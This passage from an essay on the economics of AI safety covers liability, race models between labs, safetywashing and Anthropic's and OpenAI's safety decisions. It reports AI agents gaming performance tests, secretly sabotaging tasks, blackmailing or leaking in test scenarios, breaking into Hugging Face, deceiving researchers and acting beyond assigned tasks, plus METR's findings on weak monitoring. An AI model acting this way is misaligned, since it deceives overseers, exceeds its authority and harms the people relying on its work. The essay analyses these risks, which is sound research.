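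Making the provider liable may not solve this. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider raises the provider's fees to cover it and changes nothing else. New penalties increase investment if training can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise they may reduce it by making the whole business less profitable. A legal minimum for safety works more directly, but if it is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

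Tsoy states that the model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. Bad advice from a chatbot is common enough for more data to reduce it predictably, and the agency that deployed the chatbot bears much of the loss. Catastrophes are too rare for more data to reduce them predictably, and most of the victims would never have bought the product. The damage could also be far larger than anything the companies could pay.

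### When prices fail to restrain an AI

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies a more serious failure, in which an AI agent deliberately uses its owner's resources for something else. In the November 2026 model, a firm gives an agent computing capacity *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as getting a high score on a performance test without delivering working software. It chooses *b* to maximize

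*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*<sub>0</sub>),

where Π is the firm's profit from the remaining capacity and *m* is the share of that profit the firm can expect to keep after possible losses. The last term is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. Its weight is *ψ*, and *b*<sub>0</sub> determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to the reward.

The owners in this model know the agent's objective and can predict what it will do, but they can't enforce how it uses the capacity. Market prices partly restrain the agent. When agents across the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they hire fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable. The agents then divert less than they otherwise would, but only because profit is part of their objective.

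This restraint weakens when diversion endangers all firms. Pinter assumes that the total amount of diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm at once, as a cyberattack might if it spread through shared systems. The loss destroys the firms' income but not the agents' reward from the unauthorised task. As the loss becomes more likely, honest work becomes less rewarding by comparison, so agents divert more, which raises the probability further.

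In one of Pinter's examples, this process gives the same economy two stable outcomes. Agents divert either about 3% of capacity or about 87%. The chance of a common loss, which would destroy 99% of output, is about 14% in the better outcome and 99% in the worse one. Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate that both outcomes are possible, not to predict which will occur.

Individual firms have little reason to prevent this, because each one is too small to affect the total risk. With a single industry, firms buy more AI capacity than is good for people overall. With two industries, Pinter finds cases where one industry buys too little, because its expansion would lead agents in the other to do more useful work.

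Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for fake work. In the model, more verification isn't always better. If every firm verifies more, the extra useful work pushes up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes some of the improvement. But if all firms moved a little money from buying capacity to verification, people would be better off, because the common risk would fall without reducing useful output. On this result, even people who care only about near-term benefits should want some money to go to checking AI agents instead of buying more of them.

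To estimate the size of the problem, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1–7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1–1.3%. In two of the 36 alternative scenarios the models also supplied, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. This is weak evidence, because the low diversion mostly reflects the models' own assumptions and they were assessing systems much like themselves.

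### Failures that buyers never notice

Pinter assumes that owners know their agents' objectives, but real developers may not. Customers couldn't tell a well-aligned model from one that hid its aims, so they would have no reason to pay more for research that could tell them apart.

Even a model that already causes harm may do so too rarely for any one customer to notice. Suppose a million firms each give a model 100,000 tasks a year, and it secretly sabotages one task in 100 million. That makes a thousand acts of sabotage a year, but a typical firm would suffer one every thousand years. The provider could see the pattern if it looked, but it would lose few sales by not looking if the sabotage resembled ordinary bugs.

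The incentive weakens further when the harm is delayed. If a model's hidden aims became dangerous only after several more generations of AI, this year's customers would not benefit from detecting them early. Most of the harm would also fall on people who neither bought nor sold the model, as it would in a catastrophe.

Buyers have also lacked good ways to compare products on these dangers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the standard tests for AI safety but left out research on how models work internally and on finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Neither area had well-established tests, and improvements are hard to advertise when customers can't check them.

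Companies do fund some alignment work that doesn't sell. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere published an experiment that gave models the chance to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Anthropic gained no obvious sales from it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later used the scenarios to compare models from many companies. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. A gap that large suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal and that market pressure hadn't made every developer fix the problem, though few customers would encounter it in daily use.

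It is harder to establish how much companies spend on such work. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research computing power, but that figure includes work that customers value as well as work they don't. The most discouraging case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never got most of the processors it was promised. No customer needed the team's work in 2023. That may not be the reason for the shortfall, but work without customers is easy to cut when processors are scarce.

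Companies may still fund alignment work that does not sell, because they want to keep employees who care about the transition, prepare for regulation, or avoid disaster. These motives can be strong, but they depend on who runs the company and how much competition it faces, whereas customer demand continues under any management.

### When alignment research speeds up AI

Alignment work that sells can also make AI more capable, which is a drawback for people whose goal is a good transition. This side effect of safety research is called capability spillover, and training on human feedback is the obvious example. It made a small model more useful to customers than one over a hundred times its size. OpenAI then used the same kind of training for ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money into AI development.

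A project can help overall despite spillover. If it achieves as much as all alignment researchers would otherwise achieve in six months, but brings dangerous AI three months closer, the field gains six months of work and loses three. If it achieved only two months' worth, the field would end up a month behind. This assumes that every month of research is equally valuable, which is doubtful if the last months before dangerous AI are the most productive.

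Someone with only the near-term goal counts spillover as a further benefit. The two goals therefore lead to the same decision about the six-month project but different decisions about the two-month one.

If a method makes products better, some company will probably develop it before long, so developing it now brings forward both the alignment gain and the spillover by less than it seems. This makes commercially useful alignment research less dangerous, but also a worse use of donations. Donations to it mostly save a company money, whereas research on hidden aims might not happen without them.

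### Safetywashing

Nobody has measured spillover as a number of months. Ren and colleagues studied a related problem they call "safetywashing", which is presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. For each of several dozen models, they combined the results of standard knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score. Then they checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

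A correlation of 100% would mean that a more capable model always got a safer score, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse. These are some of the results for models trained to chat:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
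| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats age, gender and racial groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and call this progress on safety without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues blame public relations, competition for grants, and a habit of counting anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

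The correlations show that more capable models score better on some safety tests, not that safety research made models more capable. A test with a high correlation can still be useful for comparing two training methods applied to the same model, because the model's capability before training can't explain the difference in results. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers tend to drop such precautions once a test becomes popular. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that remain or get worse as models get larger, rather than on those that larger models will solve anyway.

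Sycophancy is one of those problems, and customers may not help solve it, because many people like to hear that they are right. Training on human ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was almost the same, at −65.6%, in models without the training that turns them into chat assistants.

The models in that study are now very old. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and found the same problem in some of the tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same property. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it refuses harmless ones, measured something separate from capability.

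The accuracy score from a test called BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report to customers for new commercial models. Desai and colleagues found that this score is more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. A model might be asked which of two people is strong when the text gives no information about their strength. It can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so a company could raise the score by improving only the model's reasoning.

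For AI agents, the relationship between capability and safety is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on knowledge tests with their behaviour on other tasks. More knowledgeable models tended to be better at customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 when the researchers included 40 models. Samples this small can't establish whether capability makes blackmail more likely, but they give some reason to doubt that better products will automatically be free of it.

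*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 review of research on agents, is more encouraging. It reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. So some safety gains come from more than greater capability, although this result doesn't show how much the safety work adds to capability.

### What useful products contribute to safety research

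The main defence of alignment work with spillover is that useful systems provide revenue and realistic evidence. Ouyang and colleagues point out that before InstructGPT, alignment research was mostly theory, small artificial tasks and experiments on public datasets. Customers' requests differed from what those datasets contained. Nearly half were for writing of some kind, and models trained on public collections of instructions did worse on customers' requests than InstructGPT did. Working on a real product showed the team which methods helped.

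This evidence is strongest for failures that customers notice. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Some of the most useful evidence about dangerous behaviour also comes from testing models before customers use them. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Researchers could learn from that without selling the models, although the models had to be capable.

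Revenue matters because it pays for those capable models, but it also pays for capability research. Safety research gets roughly 4% of Anthropic's computing power. If the company divided additional computing power the same way, about four cents of each extra dollar spent on it would go to safety research, and some of that would fund work that customers already want. The argument from revenue would be much stronger for a company that committed a fixed share of its extra income to research on hidden aims and other dangers that customers don't pay it to find.

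## How competition changes what laboratories spend on safety

An AI company that spent a fixed share of its income on safety research that its customers don't ask for would have less left for its next model than a rival that didn't. If it then lost customers to the rival, its income would fall, leaving less for both. Several researchers have modelled this problem as a race.

### A race between two laboratories

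Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Moving resources from speed to safety slows a firm down and makes it less likely to finish first, but also makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. The winner takes most of the gain, while a catastrophe harms every firm, whoever caused it.

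A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two labs each choose to be careful, by spending heavily on safety, or fast.

- The lab that finishes first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it was careful and a 30% chance if it was fast.
- Labs that make the same choice are equally likely to finish first. A fast lab beats a careful one nine times out of ten.
- Finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20. After a catastrophe both labs get nothing.

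If both labs are careful, each can expect 0.9 × (100 + 20)/2 = 54. A fast lab with a careful rival can expect 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 20, or about 65.

| Choices | A careful lab gets | A fast lab gets | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 54 | – | 10% |
| One careful, one fast | 22 | 65 | 28% |
| Both fast | – | 42 | 30% |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever the other lab does. It gets 65 instead of 54 against a careful rival, and 42 instead of 22 against a fast one. So both go fast, which leaves each with 42 instead of the 54 it would get if both were careful, and triples the risk of catastrophe.

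Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed rather than safety, and that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

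Dropping out of the race helps only when few others are ready to step in. In the example, suppose that each lab loses 150 in a catastrophe instead of ending up with nothing. When both labs are fast, each has an expected payoff of −3, so both would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one lab dropped out and a third company took its place, the lab that left would have an expected payoff of −31. If nobody took its place, the remaining lab could be careful, and dropping out would be worth 3.

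This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about a technology they are spending billions to build. Another possible explanation is that they overestimate how much safer they are than their rivals.

### How much safety will a team give up?

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used an early model of the race to build AI to work out how far teams would cut safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

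A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster. The "enmity" *e* measures how much teams mind losing. Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs *ε*/*n*.

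The gain and the loss are equal when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *µ* = 1, the formula gives:

| Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 58% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |

A higher *µ* lowers the risk, because teams gain less by skimping on safety when skill matters more. Surprisingly, the risk is also lower when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, it is 38% in that case, 63% if each team knows only its own capability, and 59% if both know everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that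 points to the first of these reactions.

### Laboratories that want a good transition

The payoffs in the two-lab example were commercial. If both labs instead hold the transition goal, care only about avoiding catastrophe, and think they are equally dangerous, competition alone gives them no reason to hurry. Being careful lowers the risk of catastrophe whatever the other lab does, from 28% to 10% if the other lab is careful and from 30% to 28% if it is fast.

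That changes if a lab believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Let it put its own risk at 10% or 30%, as before, and its rival's at 20% if the rival is careful and 50% if the rival is fast. The lab would then estimate the total risk as follows:

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab careful | 15% | 46% |
| Lab fast | 29% | 40% |

The lab now goes fast if its rival does, because a 40% risk is better than a 46% risk. If both labs think this way, at least one must be wrong about which lab is safer, and they can end up racing as two profit-seeking labs would, although neither is after the money.

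The difference in risk doesn't need to be as large as 20 points. By the lab's own estimate, racing is safer whenever a fast rival has more than a 35% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 30% for the lab itself. Hardly anyone can judge their own work that precisely, and people who have built a company around safety have reasons to overrate theirs.

But if the rival is careful, the lab prefers to be careful too, since 15% is better than 29%. Two labs that both want a good transition can avoid the race if each is confident that the other will be careful.

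### Penalties and visible safety

In the example, a profit-seeking lab would go fast even if it were certain that its rival would be careful, because going fast has the higher payoff, 65. A penalty of 21 for going fast would make care the better choice whatever the other lab did. A penalty of 11 would work only if each lab expected the other to be careful.

Legal liability could provide that penalty only if courts or regulators punished dangerous practices and smaller accidents before a catastrophe happened. Liability for the catastrophe itself would come too late, because the lab would already have lost everything and there might be nobody left to sue it.

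Raising the value of second place would also help. If it were worth more than 50 rather than 20, neither lab would gain by being careless while the other was careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Seeing each other's safety work mainly helps labs that would hold back if they trusted one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger increased when labs could see each other's capabilities, but in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Both results are plausible, because knowing that a rival is close can tempt a lab to take risks in a single race, while labs trying to keep an agreement need to know that nobody is secretly ahead.

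For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. By making these risks more visible, the pilot could give the four companies more confidence in one another, but not in companies that did not take part.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may also delay entering a market out of self-interest, to learn from their rivals' experiments. They also find that firms hurry to enter when being first brings a large advantage, especially if the firms' technologies are similar. The leading labs seem closer to this second case, since they train similar kinds of models and compete for the same customers.

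### One speed for every laboratory

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common speed limit could achieve. It uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's work on dividing computing power, but with three competing labs. Each lab has some value to protect and competes for a commercial prize, which it is more likely to win if it arrives early. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all three.

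In this model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The prize's share of everything at stake is *π*, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. The discount rate counts *N* times because each lab bears only one *N*th of the danger that it adds. With three labs, the minimum is 8.3% a month, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points. If one rule set the same speed for every lab, the minimum would be only 0.25%, because no lab could gain on another. Gan's results are:

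| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers don't prove that the prize makes real labs hurry. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that would produce this. The labs in the model also know they face a 75% risk. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, impatience and the shared danger would lead them to put at least half of their computing power into capability research even without a prize. Real labs might be racing partly because they think the danger is small, in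 which case evidence about the danger would slow them more than a change in the prize.

In the model, better alignment research also achieves less during a race. If safety researchers learned 25% faster and labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond to the lower danger by moving faster, so it falls only to 66%. The labs also respond if each has to give safety 25% of its computing power. The risk falls to 54%, but they raise capability research from 50% to 75% of the total by taking chips from customers.

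A single lab can't lower the risk much by slowing down. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule and its two rivals didn't slow down, Gan's equations imply that the risk would fall from 75% to about 61%. Gan finds that the rivals would slow down somewhat if the first lab slowed enough, but much less than under a common rule.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, with two labs, a small restraint by one always leads the other to slow down. With four, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times what each lab has to protect, and otherwise they speed up.

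Gan also considers what would happen if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could get ahead, so each would choose the same pace as under a common rule. But labs would have to publish everything without delay, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

Governments face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. That result depends heavily on how badly a country would fare if it lost the race.

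### The case for competing

Anthropic and its defenders argue that a safety-minded lab does more good by continuing to compete than by leaving the field to rivals it considers more dangerous. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make it safe.

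A leading lab can use its revenue to study the strongest models and may be able to influence other companies and governments. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first safety policy in 2023. It adds that the principles behind these policies helped shape the European Union's code of practice and laws in California and New York, which require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

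The timing fits Anthropic's account, but the other companies may have been responding to the same public pressure. Publishing a plan also costs a company little. Some companies began blocking requests related to biological weapons, as Anthropic did, which is better evidence of influence because the blocking systems cost money and can annoy customers. Anthropic concedes that its policy created less agreement about the risks than it had hoped, and that safety has gained little support in the US federal government.

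A safety-minded lab also adds a competitor, which counts against these benefits. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the risk from 53% to 75%. To cancel out that increase at the new speed, the third lab would have to make the AI at all three labs about 45% less dangerous. In reality, the lab could add much less risk if another company would have taken the third lab's place, or if its founders would otherwise have worked for a rival.

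The argument for competing makes several claims that evidence could support or undermine:

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue pays for safety research | Safety's share holds up as the company grows | The share shrinks, or goes to work that customers already want |
| The lab sets norms | Rivals copy its costly precautions | The lab weakens its own precautions to match its rivals |
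| The lab influences policy | It wins binding rules that also cost it money | It wins rules that mainly burden competitors |
| The lab is safer than its rivals | Outside reviewers confirm it, and the lab delays risky models | Reviewers find little difference, or its releases make rivals hurry |

Anthropic's estimate of the share of computing power that goes to safety covers only one week, so it can't show a trend in spending. There is more evidence for the other claims.

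### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

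As the race models would predict, a company that says it wants a safe transition withdrew a potentially expensive promise because its competitors hadn't made the same one. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic had reasons besides competition for dropping its promise to pause. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also thought that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it might need later. For example, it cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security against theft by governments "currently not possible". But a promise to pause matters most when safeguards aren't ready, so their difficulty is a weak reason for dropping it. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared,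 pausing while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen.

The new policy still contains two promises to delay highly capable models, meaning those that could greatly speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
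- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The second promise suits the example in which each lab is careful if the other is, but a single careless competitor cancels it. The first promise does not apply in a close race. Neither promise therefore covers a close race with a careless competitor, which Anthropic considers likely.

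In return, Anthropic promises more openness, including a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other companies, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. These commitments could help rivals and governments judge whether Anthropic is being careful.

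They don't stop a dangerous release, though. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy contains no test a model must pass before Anthropic deploys it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She thinks the company has always paid too little attention to the harm existing models cause.

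If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about commitments, Anthropic may have given up some influence over its rivals' speed. But a commitment has to be credible to have that effect, and a policy that Anthropic could rewrite within weeks probably wouldn't persuade a competitor to slow down. Anthropic had already rewritten the policy in 2024 and 2025, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February.

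### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it.

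This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release even while laboratories are competing. OpenAI expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which customers want. It gave up that advantage while its competitors were releasing strong models.

The sacrifice was limited, however. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Customers want agents that follow instructions, so shelving the model may also have been the best commercial decision. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would shelve a model with a flaw that customers couldn't see.

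The decision also bears on Anthropic's argument, which depends on its rivals being more dangerous. OpenAI's record is mixed. The reported shortfall on its computing pledge and the break-in at Hugging Face count against it, but the cancelled release counts in its favour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment and gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic therefore has a stronger case for staying ahead of those three than for staying ahead of OpenAI.

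### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders check its safety claims. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, then a revised version, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly.

In August, Anthropic published a longer report on the risks from its models. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed some embarrassing incidents, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have volunteered this. The incident also shows that Anthropic's safeguards had failed.

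In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But METR thought the low risk was mainly due to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

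The review supports the claim that a leading lab can set a norm of openness, because Anthropic let a critic see confidential evidence and publish an unflattering verdict. It gives much less support to the claim that Anthropic's AI is safe because Anthropic builds it. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, that protection will weaken as Anthropic improves them, and competition pushes it to do so quickly.

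The review covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company is safer than its rivals. A competitor with worse safeguards might not have asked for a review. To test the argument for competing, METR or a similar organization would need the same access to every leading lab.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

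Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but did so openly, publishing the new policy with a long explanation. It is also clearly racing. Mowshowitz concluded from its stock market filing that it won't limit its pace unilaterally. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned in September and said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety. That is one person's judgement, but he had worked at both companies.

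The charge about lobbying is harder to assess, and the statement gives no examples. Amodei has proposed speed limits on self-improving AI, which would restrict Anthropic along with everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita points out that common rules can benefit firms by reducing the pressure to sacrifice safety. So a rule can serve Anthropic's interests and still make the transition safer.

The signers want different things. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. Nate Soares, who wants the option to stop it, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, one of the companies with a failing safety grade. The range of signers shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they wouldn't agree on what the company should do instead.

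Anthropic answers the main charge as it did in February, by saying that the world could be less safe if it stopped and others didn't. Its August report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company. Neither side has shown what Anthropic's rivals would do without it. The signers would need evidence that those rivals would slow down, or at least that Anthropic makes them go faster, while Anthropic would need evidence that its precautions improve safety at other labs by more than the pressure to compete with it reduces safety there.

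Anthropic's policy provides a test of its priorities that doesn't require guessing about a world without the company. Anthropic has promised that if it ever gets a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It would lose revenue and perhaps its lead by delaying, so keeping the promise would be better evidence of its priorities than anything it did in 2026.

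## Near-term uses of AI that also improve the odds

An AI laboratory that slows down for safety loses revenue and perhaps its lead. Some uses of AI might avoid that trade-off because they help people now and make the transition safer. For example, AI that helps design antiviral drugs could cure patients this decade and make an engineered pandemic less deadly. Favouring such uses is a form of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

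### Choosing what arrives first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors come before new biological weapons. EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that he offered this as an alternative to slowing down all technology. He argued that it is probably impossible to stop people developing a technology with large commercial potential. For some technologies, such as nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments and funders can still influence which technologies arrive first.

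Bostrom included superintelligence on his list of technologies to speed up. He thought people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would reduce many other risks. So the principle doesn't automatically favour slower AI.

Sandberg gives a simpler example in *Differential Technology Development*. A powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, but researchers are already working on encryption that would withstand it. If, to use invented dates, the quantum computer arrives in 15 years and everyone finishes switching to the new encryption in 20, secrets are exposed for five years.

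- Doubling the speed of all technology shortens the exposure to two and a half years.
- Halving the speed of all technology lengthens it to ten.
- Finishing the switch five years sooner, and changing nothing else, removes it.

The last option is the safest, and it doesn't require anyone to give up quantum computers. Sandberg adds that a ban fails if one developer ignores it, while a protective technology may need only one willing funder.

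Most cases are harder than encryption. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) point out in *Differential technology development* that people have to foresee a technology's effects and be able to speed up or delay its arrival. They think both are sometimes possible. Sandberg describes a failure of foresight. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to develop the stealth bomber.

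Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, and AI is one of them. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same pattern-recognition methods can detect a cyberattack or help one escape detection, depending on how people develop, deploy and control them. Judging particular uses of AI therefore makes more sense than judging AI as a whole.

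### Medicine and biodefence

Medicine is the most popular near-term use of AI, but only part of it protects against catastrophe. A broad antiviral or a faster way to make vaccines could stop a pandemic, while a new cancer drug would not. Amodei suggests that better treatment of mental illness might also stabilise society, which is possible but too indirect to count for much.

The knowledge behind a treatment can also help someone make a weapon. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, explains why AI may help attackers more than defenders. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders are held up more by physical things such as factories and equipment. The paper reports that as of mid-2025 AI gave novices no significant help in making biological weapons, but that models have since kept improving on every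 biology benchmark, including tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The 2025 result is therefore only weak evidence that the models of late 2026 wouldn't help novices make such weapons.

AI companies have noticed the problem. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* describes OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, a programme meant to "advance defensive acceleration in biology". Defensive acceleration is Vitalik Buterin's term for an idea much like Bostrom's. The aim is sensible, but the programme's existence doesn't show that defenders are gaining on attackers.

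The safest investments give attackers no useful information. Fist and colleagues recommend spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that would look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients. AI could search the results for new threats. They also want stockpiles of respirators, spare factory capacity, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. They suggest restricting access to the small part of pathogen data that would be most useful to an attacker. Most medical research could then go as fast as possible.

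### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

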